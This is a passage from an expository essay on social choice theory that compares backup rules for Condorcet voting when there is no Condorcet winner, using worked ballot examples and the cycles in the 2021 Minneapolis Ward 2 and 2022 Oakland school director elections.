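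If no candidate withdrew and none of the 100 voters changed their ranking, the second vote would eliminate B and elect C, as Condorcet–Hare does. But A's supporters all rank C last. If A shared their view, A would have a reason to withdraw, because B would then beat C by 65 to 35. Withdrawing would still be a large sacrifice for A, who has the most first choices and whose only defeat was by eight votes.

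The main argument for the procedure is that it helps counter strategic voting. In the earlier example, 45 voters rank A, B, C; 10 rank B, A, C; 10 rank B, C, A; and 35 rank C, B, A. If A's supporters bury B, Condorcet–Hare elects A. Under Dodgson–Hare, C can withdraw, and B then beats A by 55 to 45. If C stays in, the 55 voters who prefer B to A can put B first on the second ballot, which gives B a majority. Green-Armytage thinks the public might easily spot the trick, because the honest rankings fit a left–right line and the false ones don't.

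The appendix proves that on a single line, some candidate or group of candidates always has a reason to undo such a scheme. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner and supporters of Y, to X's left, bury X, which works only if some candidate Z then beats X. As in Black's proof, the same majority prefers X to every candidate on the left, including Y, and has no reason to join the scheme, so Z can't be on the left. Z must therefore be on the right, which means Z prefers X to Y and gains by withdrawing.

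In Green-Armytage's simulations with 999 voters, Dodgson–Hare was immune to manipulation by any group in 100% of elections with one dimension of opinion and 99.9% of those with two or four. Condorcet–Hare did worse in all three cases. These figures assume that candidates quit whenever doing so elects someone closer to their own views, but real politicians may refuse or ask for something in return.

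Withdrawals also create a new opportunity for deception. In the same example, suppose 32 of A's supporters rank A, C, B and the other 13 insincerely rank B, A, C. If nobody withdraws and the ballots stay the same, A drops out first and C wins. If B prefers A to C and believes the result, B may quit to stop C, which elects A. If this trick always worked, Dodgson–Hare's scores would fall to between 66% and 70%. It probably wouldn't work often, because B can make it backfire by staying in the race.

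### Equal chances for everyone in the top cycle

Officials already use chance to settle exact ties. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, mention a card draw for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona; a coin toss in a mayoral race in Wendell, Idaho; and a dice roll in a council election in Sealy, Texas. They regard a cycle as a generalized tie and think chance should settle it too.

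The simplest draw gives every member of the top cycle the same chance. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, give an argument for stopping at the top cycle and leaving the final choice to a lottery or a chairperson. They prove that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only method using only margins that resists strategic voting. However, they count a false ballot as successful only if the voter prefers every added candidate to everyone in the original group, and everyone in the new group to every candidate removed. On the 100 ballots, six of A's supporters could put B first and replace a three-way draw with a certain win for B. This doesn't count as a success because it removes A, whom they prefer to B, but a voter who likes B almost as much as A and fears C would gladly vote this way.

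Giving the candidates equal chances also discards much of the information on the ballots. C, who lost by 30, gets the same chance as A, who lost by eight. In the earlier four-candidate pattern, Y has a one-in-four chance of winning even though every voter ranks X above Y. Brandt and Lederer find this tolerable because it should rarely happen in a large electorate.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery sets each candidate's chance of winning so that no single candidate or other lottery is preferred to it by a majority margin on average. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who rediscovered it and studied it in detail in 1984. Kreweras's version uses only who beats whom, so it gives each candidate in a three-way cycle an equal chance. Fishburn's version can use the margins.

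To test a lottery against a candidate, multiply each possible winner's margin over that candidate by the winner's chance, counting defeats as negative, and add the results. The lottery is maximal if the total is never below zero. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of A, B and C on the 100 ballots. Against A, the lottery loses 10 votes when it picks B and gains eight when it picks C, so a balance requires 10*b* = 8*c*. Against B, it gains 10 with A and loses 30 with C, so 10*a* = 30*c*. Since the chances add up to one, A gets 30/48, B gets 8/48 and C gets 10/48. All three average margins are then zero:

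- Against A: (8/48 × −10) + (10/48 × 8) = 0
- Against B: (30/48 × 10) + (10/48 × −30) = 0
- Against C: (30/48 × −8) + (8/48 × 30) = 0

In any three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a chance proportional to the margin between the other two. A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games. In this case, each player names a candidate, and the player whose candidate wins the pairwise contest collects the margin from the other. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for this game, which in a three-way cycle is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes.

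The table compares this lottery with equal chances and with drawing one ballot and electing its first choice.

| Draw | A | B | C | Average margin against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −0.7 | −6.7 | +7.3 |
| One random ballot | 46% | 19% | 35% | +0.9 | −5.9 | +2.0 |
| Maximal lottery | 62.5% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner a 100% chance of winning and candidates outside the top cycle no chance. In the four-candidate pattern, W, X and Z each have a one-third chance and Y has none.

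Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries is the only rule, with or without lotteries, that meets two reasonable conditions. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. Second, near-copies of a candidate must split that candidate's chance of winning according to how they fare against each other, and leave everyone else's chance unchanged. If a near-copy of C joined the 100-ballot election, A would keep its 30/48 chance and B its 8/48. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the proof from shares of voters to electorates with a finite number of voters.

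### False ballots and lotteries

Brandt (2023), in *Fishburn's Maximal Lotteries*, lists a weak form of resistance to strategic voting among the merits of maximal lotteries, but a single voter can still gain on the 100 ballots. Suppose one of the 26 who rank C, B, A falsely ranks C, A, B. A now beats B by 12, and the chances become 60% for A, 16% for B and 24% for C, which is a gain for the voter's favourite and a loss for both rivals. The same change shows that extra support can hurt a candidate, since A does better against B but ends up with a smaller chance. C's chance has to rise to offset A's larger win over B, because only C beats A. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) cites a finding that maximal lotteries are open to manipulation in most elections where every candidate loses to somebody.

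When there is a Condorcet winner, burying that candidate is a gamble. In the earlier example, 45 voters rank A, B, C; 20 rank B, A, C; 20 rank B, C, A; and 15 rank C, B, A, so B is the Condorcet winner. If all 45 of A's supporters bury B, A's chance of winning is 33%, B's is 50% and C's is 17%. If only 36 do, A's chance is 5%, and C, the buriers' last choice, has a 24% chance. The smallest-loss rule would still elect B if only 36 buried, so under that rule they would be no worse off than if they had voted sincerely.

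### Delay, cost and distrust of chance

A draw costs almost nothing and takes minutes, while Dodgson–Hare may need a second national vote. A draw also avoids the need to define the "top" candidates, but somebody must still make an arbitrary choice between equal chances, a random ballot and a maximal lottery. A's chance of winning ranges from 33% to 62.5% depending on that choice.

The maximal lottery's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it concerns an average. On the 100 ballots, 54 voters have reason to prefer appointing C outright to holding the draw. The 35 who rank C first can't get anyone they like better from the draw, and the 19 who rank B, C, A are far more likely to get A from it than B. The average margin is still zero because the other 46 voters have more to gain from the draw, on average, than these 54 have to lose.

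William Riker, a political scientist, objected that an outcome which depends on chance can't be a pure expression of the voters' will. Rivest and Shen reply that lotteries serve the voters' will better, since voters on average never prefer another system's winners. But in their own simulations of 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, the lottery's winner led the winner under Schulze's method by an average of less than 0.01 votes. They concede that voters may find the reasoning confusing and that such an election would be difficult to audit.

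Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial, though Athens chose officials by lot. They see more promise in lotteries for groups that vote often, such as coworkers choosing where to have lunch, because good and bad luck even out over many draws. A state that has a cycle once in several decades would hold one draw in that time, too few for luck to even out. In the 100-ballot example, C would have about a one-in-five chance of taking office despite suffering the heaviest defeat. Foley and Maskin say research hasn't answered how much the backup rule matters for public acceptance.

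For people who object to drawing lots, Rivest and Shen offer a version that elects the candidate with the highest probability in the maximal lottery, which is A on the 100 ballots. In any three-way cycle, this elects the same candidate as dropping the one with the heaviest defeat and choosing the winner between the other two.

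## Real elections that had no Condorcet winner

For a long time, most ranked ballots available to researchers came from professional societies and trade unions. Many American places that use instant runoff now publish their ballots, so anyone can work out the pairwise contests. Researchers have checked hundreds of single-seat American elections and found only two without a Condorcet winner: a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California.

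### How often it happens

Foley and Maskin summarise four studies. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined 185 American elections from 2002 to 2022 and found the two cases above. Nicholas Stephanopoulos found one case among 155 state and local elections in New South Wales, Australia, from 2015 to 2023. Nicolaus Tideman found none in 87 leadership elections in British organisations, mostly trade unions. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter found none in 12 elections for president of the American Psychological Association.

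The American and Australian studies left out elections in which a candidate had a majority of first choices, since that candidate is always the Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023), an earlier version of the American study, estimates that there were at least 100 such elections. Including them would bring the American rate below 1%. The sample is also lopsided, because 120 of the 182 elections in that version came from New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland. The absence of cycles in the sets of 87 and 12 elections is weak evidence that cycles are rarer elsewhere. If one election in 100 had a cycle, a set of 87 would contain none about 42% of the time, and a set of 12 about 89% of the time.

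Three other studies use a wider range of data. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) analyses political elections in three countries and online polls run on CIVS. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) includes union ballots that Tideman collected. *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses opinion surveys taken after national elections.

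| Study | Data | Total | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and Volić | American elections, including 28 in the American Psychological Association | 538 | 2 |
| Todd and Volić | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Todd and Volić | Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
| Todd and Volić | Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |
| Calia and colleagues | Elections in trade unions and similar bodies | 69 | 3 |
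| Barbaro and Kurella | Surveys from 59 countries | 253 | 1 |

The American data run to 2024 and contain no case after Oakland.

Reports conflict on whether any of the Australian elections studied lacked a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić, using data from Stephanopoulos, found a Condorcet winner every time, but Foley and Maskin report one exception, a mayor's race that they don't name. In an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, Stephanopoulos writes that a Condorcet winner "almost always exists", which fits Foley and Maskin's account better. The backup rules can't be compared on that race without its vote counts.

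The union figures conflict too, since Tideman reported no case in 87 elections and Calia and colleagues found three in 69. Some of those three may be due to ties. A candidate who ties a pairwise contest hasn't beaten everyone, so an election can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle. Ties are common when few people vote, and they probably also explain many of the online polls that had no Condorcet winner. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots.

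Most of the Scottish elections fill three or four seats, and parties often run several candidates. McCune and Wilson caution that the resulting ballots look very different from those in a single-seat race (*Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, 2026). A cycle may also have no consequences when there are several seats to fill. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith formed the top cycle among eight candidates, and all three won seats.

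Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from many more countries, but the respondents rated parties and candidates, and the researchers converted those ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. When they redrew the sample 10,000 times, about 70% of the new samples had no cycle, so the cycle may be an accident of who answered the survey. They also judge from earlier research that the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American election probably had cycles.

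### Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021

On 2 November 2021, five candidates ran for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Cam Gordon, the incumbent, was a Green. Yusra Arab and Tom Anderson belonged to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, the Minnesota branch of the Democrats. Robin Wonsley Worlobah was a democratic socialist, and Guy Gaskin was a Republican. Instant runoff eliminated Anderson and Gaskin first. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the 8,915 ballots that remained.

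| First choice | Ballots | Then Arab | Then Gordon | Then Worlobah | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 3,236 | | 908 | 756 | 1,572 |
| Worlobah | 2,879 | 1,088 | 1,299 | | 492 |
| Gordon | 2,800 | 801 | 1,177 | | 822 |

On these ballots, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The margins are 225, 73 and 19. Each of the three also beats Anderson and Gaskin.

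Worlobah won officially. Gordon, who had 79 fewer first choices than Worlobah, was eliminated in third place, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes. Condorcet–Hare would also elect Worlobah.

The smallest-loss rule elects Arab, who lost by only 19 votes. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under this rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. That doesn't match the margins they print, but it does match if a defeat is measured by the number of votes against the loser. Worlobah's defeat is then the smallest, with 3,708 votes against, compared with 4,056 against Arab and 4,324 against Gordon.

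Black's method also elects Arab. Among the three, the summed margins are 206 for Arab, −54 for Worlobah and −152 for Gordon. Total vote runoff drops Gordon and elects Worlobah by 19 votes, as in the official count.

Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff would elect the same candidate as total vote runoff if only these three had run, but the other two candidates change the finalists. With all five, Todd and Volić's margins add up to 8,528 for Arab, 6,632 for Gordon and 6,242 for Worlobah. Gordon is ahead of Worlobah because Gordon beat Gaskin by 309 more votes than Worlobah did, and Anderson by 175 more. Arab and Gordon are therefore the finalists, and Arab wins by 225. This is a milder, real version of the problem in the six-candidate example. The winner still comes from the top cycle, but Gaskin and Anderson, who lost to all three leaders, determine who reaches the final. If the runoff admitted only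 the top cycle, Worlobah would replace Gordon in the final and win.

Arab would have been the Condorcet winner if ten voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had reversed the two. Worlobah would have needed 37 such reversals against Gordon, and Gordon would have needed 113 against Arab. Todd and Volić put Worlobah's lead over Arab at 15 votes instead of 19, in which case eight reversals would have been enough for Arab.

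### Oakland, School Director District 4, 2022

Oakland's school director election in November 2022 had three candidates, apart from write-ins, and voters could rank them all. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the 26,432 ballots.

| First choice | Ballots | Then Resnick | Then Hutchinson | Then Manigo | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Resnick | 10,015 | | 3,095 | 3,180 | 3,740 |
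| Mike Hutchinson | 8,227 | 2,337 | | 3,563 | 2,327 |
| Pecolia Manigo | 8,190 | 2,150 | 4,194 | | 1,846 |

Resnick beats Manigo by 599 votes (12,352 to 11,753), Manigo beats Hutchinson by 48 (11,370 to 11,322), and Hutchinson beats Resnick by 256 (12,421 to 12,165).

Under instant runoff, Manigo is eliminated, 37 first choices behind Hutchinson, and Hutchinson then beats Resnick. But officials first declared Resnick the winner because the software had the wrong setting. It omitted 235 ballots from the first count of the three candidates because they had a write-in or a blank in first place. This put Hutchinson 41 votes behind Manigo, so the software eliminated Hutchinson, and Resnick beat Manigo. Resnick took office on 9 December, and the county's Registrar of Voters announced the mistake on 28 December. Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

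The smallest-loss rule elects Hutchinson, whether it measures a defeat by the margin or by the votes against the loser. The summed margins are 343 for Resnick, 208 for Hutchinson and −551 for Manigo. The 2016 runoff and total vote runoff therefore drop Manigo and elect Hutchinson, who beats Resnick by 256 votes. Black's method elects Resnick.

Under Black's method, Resnick leads Hutchinson by only 67.5 votes of aggregate support out of more than 79,000 if unranked candidates share votes equally. Todd and Volić's slightly different margins for the same election (557, 46 and 299) shrink the lead to 2.5 votes. McCune's totals put Hutchinson ahead if write-in candidates also count. A court reviewing such a result would have to decide whether to include a handful of write-in names in the total.

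In this election, 25 voters could have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner by reversing the order of Hutchinson and Manigo on their ballots. Resnick would have needed 129 reversals and Manigo 300. McCune thinks Hutchinson was the best choice on these ballots, partly because Hutchinson's loss was the smallest.

The candidates tie on Maskin and Robinette's diversity score in both elections. Each of the nine possible ballots passes the 5% cutoff in Oakland, and also in Minneapolis once Anderson and Gaskin are out, so all the candidates score 3. The rule then falls back on first choices and elects the same people as Condorcet–Hare.

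### The missing second choices

In both cities, the number of voters who ranked neither candidate in a pair was larger than the margin between the two. In Minneapolis, 822 voters ranked neither Arab nor Worlobah, who were 19 votes apart. In Oakland, 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes.

Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, so a voter who ranked Gaskin, Anderson and Gordon could not also rank Arab or Worlobah. McCune suggests that the cycle might have disappeared if people had been able to rank all five. Oakland did not have this problem, but many voters there still left candidates unranked, which is normal. Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters in 430 single-seat elections ranked only one candidate.

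McCune and Wilson test how much the missing choices matter by filling them in on ballots that name a single candidate. They assume that, in each city, these voters had the same second preferences, in the same proportions, as other voters with the same first choice. Both cycles remain. In Minneapolis, Arab would beat Gordon by about 182 votes, Gordon would beat Worlobah by 217, and Worlobah would beat Arab by 175. In Oakland, Resnick would beat Manigo by about 115 votes, Manigo would beat Hutchinson by 99, and Hutchinson would beat Resnick by 851. However, the winners under several rules change. For Minneapolis, the table covers only the last three candidates.

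| Rule | Minneapolis, as cast | Minneapolis, filled in | Oakland, as cast | Oakland, filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Worlobah | Worlobah | Hutchinson | Hutchinson |
| Smallest loss, by margin | Arab | Arab | Hutchinson | Hutchinson |
| Black's method | Arab | Gordon | Resnick | Hutchinson |
| Total vote runoff and 2016 runoff | Worlobah | Arab | Hutchinson | Manigo |

The rules that use aggregate support are unstable here. The smallest-loss result in Minneapolis is also fragile, because Arab's defeat is only about six votes smaller than Gordon's after incomplete ballots are filled in. Voters who name only one candidate may not think like those who name two, and some probably have no second preference.

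The way short ballots are scored can decide the winner, even if nobody guesses at the missing preferences. If aggregate support includes only the preferences that voters wrote down, Worlobah comes last of the three in Minneapolis, and total vote runoff elects Arab. If an Oakland ballot naming one candidate gives each of the others a full vote, Resnick comes last, and both total vote runoff and the 2016 runoff elect Manigo. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares several ways of scoring short ballots. All elect Arab in Minneapolis, but in Oakland four elect Resnick and one elects Hutchinson. Maskin and Sen's 2016 wording doesn't say how to treat candidates whom a voter leaves off, and in both elections that choice could change the winner.

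### Ballots cast under a different rule

None of the political elections in these datasets used a Condorcet method, and Foley and Maskin warn that voters or candidates might behave differently under one. In Oakland, Manigo beats Hutchinson only because of the second choices of Resnick's 10,015 supporters, which didn't count in the actual election because Resnick reached the final round. Among all other voters, Hutchinson leads Manigo by 37 votes. Resnick's supporters had little reason to think hard about Manigo versus Hutchinson, and 37% of them ranked nobody else.

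Under a Condorcet method, Resnick's voters would have had a reason to rank the other candidates, but also a reason to rank them insincerely. If the smallest-loss rule had been used and 105 of the 3,095 who ranked Hutchinson second had put Manigo there instead, Hutchinson's loss to Manigo would have grown from 48 votes to 258. That is slightly more than Resnick's loss of 256, so Resnick would have won. Nobody could have gained this way under instant runoff. Strategic voting like this could make cycles more common than the published ballots suggest, although a campaign would have needed very good polling to know that 105 votes were enough.

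Foley and Maskin consider instant runoff's effect on who runs perhaps more serious. A moderate who expects to be squeezed out may never run, and the data can't show how voters would have ranked someone who wasn't on the ballot. It is hard to say whether more moderates would mean more cycles, but adding one can't create a cycle if voters rank candidates by how close they are to their own position on a left-right scale.

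That sorting failed in the two American elections. Among ballots that name at least two of the three leading candidates, each candidate comes last on at least 28% in Minneapolis and 29% in Oakland, so nobody is the natural middle candidate. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich came last on only 6%. Foley and Maskin expect partisan contests to have Condorcet winners, and argue that local elections like these are poor evidence against that view because they tend to be less partisan. This fits Oakland, where the race was nonpartisan, better than Minneapolis, where the candidates had party labels. But the three in the Minneapolis cycle were a Green, a Democrat and a democratic socialist, and a left–right line may not separate three people on the same side of it. A district where one side dominates could easily produce such a field again.

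## How the backup rules compare

All the backup rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there isn't, each rule needs information beyond who beats whom, and that information differs from rule to rule.

| Backup rule | What it uses besides who beats whom | Winner on the 100 ballots | Always elects from the top cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff | Aggregate support, to pick two finalists | A | No, can fail with six candidates |
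| Condorcet–Hare | First choices | C | No, can fail with five |
| Woodall, Benham, Smith–IRV, Tideman's alternative | First choices | C | Yes |
| Bottom-two runoff | First choices | A | Yes |
| Black's method | Aggregate support | B | No, can fail with five |
| Total vote runoff, Nanson's method | Aggregate support, recalculated each round | A | Yes |
| Smallest-loss rule | Size of the worst defeat | A | No, can fail with four |
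| Ranked pairs, Schulze's method | Size of every win | A | Yes |
| Most wins, then smallest loss | Size of the leaders' defeats | A | Yes |
| Most wins, then aggregate support | Aggregate support | B | Yes |
| Diversity score | Number of different rankings behind each candidate | C | Yes |
| Dodgson–Hare | Withdrawals and a second ballot | C, if nobody withdraws or changes a ranking | Yes |
| Equal-chance draw | Nothing | A, B or C, one-third each | Yes |
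| Maximal lottery | Margins | A 62.5%, C 20.8%, B 16.7% | Yes |

A wins under most of the rules, but that is weak evidence for A. In a three-way cycle with unequal margins, the smallest-loss rule, ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Nanson's method and the rule that combines most wins with the smallest loss always elect the same candidate, so their agreement counts as only one argument for A. Whether other rules agree depends on the ballots. In Minneapolis, Black's method elected the same candidate as the smallest-loss rule, and total vote runoff elected the same candidate as Condorcet–Hare.

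Four of the rules can elect somebody outside the top cycle. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the contest to candidates in the top cycle, but then, as with Smith–IRV, extra ballots that rank the winner first could make the winner lose. Some defects of this kind are unavoidable.

### Voters who would do better at home

Positive involvement requires that adding voters who rank the winner first never makes that candidate lose. This seems like a minimal requirement for a voting rule, but few Condorcet methods meet it. Brandt and colleagues trace the argument explaining why to Moulin and to Joaquín Pérez.

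A Condorcet method with positive involvement can't elect X if some candidate Y beats X by more than Y's own worst loss. If it did, we could add voters who rank X first and Y second, one more than the size of Y's worst loss. Y would then beat every candidate other than X. Y would also still beat X, because with complete rankings the margins are all odd or all even, so Y's original lead over X was at least two larger than its worst loss and therefore larger than the number of new voters. Y would be the Condorcet winner, so adding voters who ranked X first would have made X lose, which violates positive involvement. This is why positive involvement excluded B and C on the 100 ballots.

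With four or more candidates, the same argument proves Moulin's theorem that under every Condorcet method, voters sometimes get a better result by not voting. We can compare the results on Nurmi's 19 ballots, where voting backfired under the smallest-loss rule, with and without the four voters who rank C, A, B, D.

| Contest | 15 voters | All 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B wins by 3 | A wins by 1 |
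| A and C | C wins by 3 | C wins by 7 |
| A and D | A wins by 5 | A wins by 9 |
| B and C | B wins by 9 | B wins by 5 |
| B and D | D wins by 7 | D wins by 3 |
| C and D | D wins by 7 | D wins by 3 |

With 15 voters, D beats B and C by 7 and has a worst loss of 5, so neither B nor C can win. A beats D by 5 and has a worst loss of 3, so D can't win either, and A must be the winner. When four more voters take part, C beats A by 7 and has a worst loss of 5, which excludes A. B beats C by 5 and has a worst loss of 3, which excludes C. The winner must now be B or D, and the four voters like both less than A, so they get a worse result by voting. A method could avoid this only by electing a candidate excluded above, and then voters can already get a worse result by turning out to support the winner.

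Moulin's proof needs 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues report a later proof that needs 12, the fewest possible. With three candidates, the smallest-loss rule avoids the problem, and so do some rules that differ from it only in how they break ties, such as Nanson's method. By the theorem described earlier, any other Condorcet method that avoids it can give a different result when every ballot is doubled.

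Exploiting the paradox would require knowing almost exactly how everyone else would vote. The bigger objection is that officials would have trouble justifying the result to the four voters.

A candidate who wins in each of two districts should presumably win when officials count the districts together, but Condorcet methods can't guarantee this, even with three candidates. Suppose that in one district two voters rank A, B, C; two rank B, C, A; and two rank C, A, B. Each candidate wins one contest and loses one, both by 4 to 2, so suppose a tie-break elects A. In the other district, two voters rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner. In the combined count, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4. If the tie-break had chosen B or C, a matching second district would cause the same problem. Brandt and colleagues show that no Condorcet method avoids this problem once there are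 eight voters, though the Borda count always does.

### Four criteria that no rule can meet

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no voting method meets all of these conditions:

- Condorcet winner criterion: a candidate who beats everyone wins.
- Condorcet loser criterion: a candidate who loses to everyone never wins.
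- Positive involvement, as above.
- Resolvability: if several candidates tie for victory, one additional voter could make any one of them the sole winner.

Any three of the criteria can be satisfied together. The Borda count fails only the Condorcet winner criterion, the smallest-loss rule fails only the Condorcet loser criterion, and ranked pairs fails only positive involvement.

The proof follows five candidates through five elections. At each step, the argument about worst losses limits who can win.

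| Election | Voters | Change from the previous election | Not excluded by worst losses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | | A, D | A |
| 2 | 245 | 26 voters who rank A first join | | A |
| 3 | 238 | 7 voters who rank D first leave | B, D | B |
| 4 | 261 | 23 voters who rank B first join | | B |
| 5 | 254 | 7 voters who rank D first leave | D | Nobody |

In election 1, D loses to everyone, by 1, 1, 5 and 41. The worst-loss argument doesn't exclude D, because each rival has lost to somebody by at least 81, but the Condorcet loser criterion does, so A wins. By positive involvement, A is still among the winners of election 2, and if there is a tie, resolvability means that adding one voter can make A the sole winner. This voter stays for the later elections, where the gaps between margins are too large for one ballot to matter. D can't win election 3, because D would then lose when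 seven voters who rank D first returned, which would violate positive involvement. So B wins election 3, and B wins election 4 for the same reasons that A won election 2. In election 5, D is the only candidate not yet excluded, but D can't win for the same reason as in election 3.

Holliday also shows that the theorem still holds if resolvability allows any fixed number of extra voters. With three candidates, the smallest-loss rule meets all four conditions. Nobody has settled whether any method can meet them with exactly four candidates.

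For a public office, the Condorcet loser criterion looks like the hardest condition to give up. When a rule violates it, anyone who reads the published totals can see that the winner lost to every rival, whereas a failure of positive involvement shows up only if someone recounts the election without some of the ballots.

### Ties that one voter cannot break

The remaining option is to give up resolvability, as Holliday and Pacuit (2020) do with the rule they propose in *Split Cycle*. It finds the narrowest win in each cycle, discards all of those wins, and elects every candidate who has no defeat left. Holliday and Pacuit recommend it partly because it applies one principle to every election, while Maskin and Sen's proposal elects Condorcet winners for one reason and the winner of a runoff for another. On the 100 ballots, it discards C's win over A, and A wins.

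With four candidates, Split Cycle can leave more than one undefeated. In the earlier election, W beats X by 10 and Y by 4, X beats Z by 8 and Y by 2, Y beats Z by 12, and Z beats W by 6. Split Cycle discards Z's win over W and both of Y's defeats, so W and Y tie. Of the other rules, ranked pairs elects W and the smallest-loss rule elects Y. One more voter couldn't make W the sole winner under Split Cycle. At best, that voter would raise W's margin over Y to 5 and lower Z's margin over W to 5, and Split Cycle would still discard both wins.

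Holliday and Pacuit suggest breaking such ties by lot or by a runoff between the undefeated candidates, in which more people could vote. With unchanged ballots, W would beat Y by 52 to 48. The runoff resembles Maskin and Sen's idea but chooses the finalists in a more principled way, although there won't always be two. The theorem still applies, however. Holliday notes that the proof also covers methods that always produce a single winner when no two margins are equal. Split Cycle followed by runoffs on the same ballots is such a method, and it never elects a Condorcet loser, so it must sometimes fail positive involvement.

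Counting only pairwise wins would be worse, since every three-way cycle would end in a tie. Using aggregate support or the smallest loss as a tiebreak makes unresolved ties extremely rare in a large electorate.

### Losing candidates who change the winner

In everyday speech, a spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. Holliday and Pacuit think voting rules shouldn't try to prevent every such case, and the 100 ballots show why. If A wins, C can complain that A would have lost if B hadn't run. If B wins, A can make the same complaint about C, and if C wins, B can make it about A. But in each case, the complaining candidate lost head-to-head to the supposed spoiler.

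Immunity to spoilers protects a candidate only against newcomers whom that candidate beats and who don't win. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate the spoiler problem with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. In their version, 37% of voters rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third. Another 29% rank the Democrat, the Progressive, then the Republican, and 34% rank the Progressive, the Democrat, then the Republican. Instant runoff drops the Democrat and elects the Progressive. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have won by 66 to 34, and 63% of voters prefer the Democrat to the Republican.

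With three candidates, every Condorcet method is immune, because a candidate who beats both the other rival and the newcomer is the Condorcet winner. The methods begin to differ with four candidates. Under the smallest-loss rule, a newcomer who loses to A doesn't affect A's worst loss and can only increase the other candidates' worst losses, so either A still wins or the newcomer does. The rule that combines most wins with the smallest loss is immune for a similar reason. A gains a win over the newcomer, the other candidates gain at most one win each, and those who also beat the newcomer have no new loss.

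Aggregate support offers no such protection, because it also counts how heavily each candidate beats the newcomer. This is why Anderson and Gaskin's candidacies would have made Worlobah lose the Minneapolis seat under Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff. Condorcet–Hare also lacks this protection, as Green-Armytage's first 15-voter example shows.

Immunity still permits the newcomer to win. When D joins the 100 ballots as the only candidate of a party with 49 voters, the smallest-loss rule switches from A to D, although 51 voters prefer A to D. Holliday and Pacuit's stricter condition, stability for winners, forbids this. Split Cycle meets that condition by allowing ties.

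### Explaining the rule to voters

William Poundstone complains that people like the idea of a candidate beating everyone one on one until they hear about cycles, "beat-paths" and "cloneproof Schwartz sequential dropping". Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four*, answers that a Condorcet method doesn't need these terms. Holliday's own rule elects the candidate with the most wins and breaks ties by smallest loss. The smallest-loss rule and Black's method can also be stated in a sentence. Maskin and Sen's runoff seems simple, but the way to choose its two top candidates is harder to explain. The diversity score needs a cutoff that is hard to justify to a voter.

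In *Bracket Voting*, Foley (2026) argues that when voters' preferences don't point to any one winner, the most anyone can ask for is a fair procedure, and that a procedure is fair only if voters understand it. Foley also counts the need for any backup rule as a disadvantage of Condorcet methods compared with instant runoff. The paper proposes a bracket modeled on sports tournaments. A preliminary round produces four candidates, and officials use the rankings to hold two semifinals and a final, normally matching the first seed with the fourth and the second with the third. A Condorcet winner wins every match, whatever the seeding, and the bracket still produces a winner when there is a cycle.

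The seeding still acts as a backup rule, though, because it decides who wins a cycle. Suppose A, B and C run with the 100 ballots, along with a fourth candidate, D, whom everyone ranks last. Whoever meets D in the semifinals wins the election. If A meets D, B beats C in the other semifinal and then loses to A. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. With the usual seeding and D in fourth place, the leader of the preliminary round meets D and always wins such a cycle, so the rule amounts to plurality. Foley replies that a candidate who wins a semifinal and a final shouldn't also have to beat the loser of the other semifinal. Sports fans accept this, but a losing party might be less willing to accept a draw that officials could have arranged differently.

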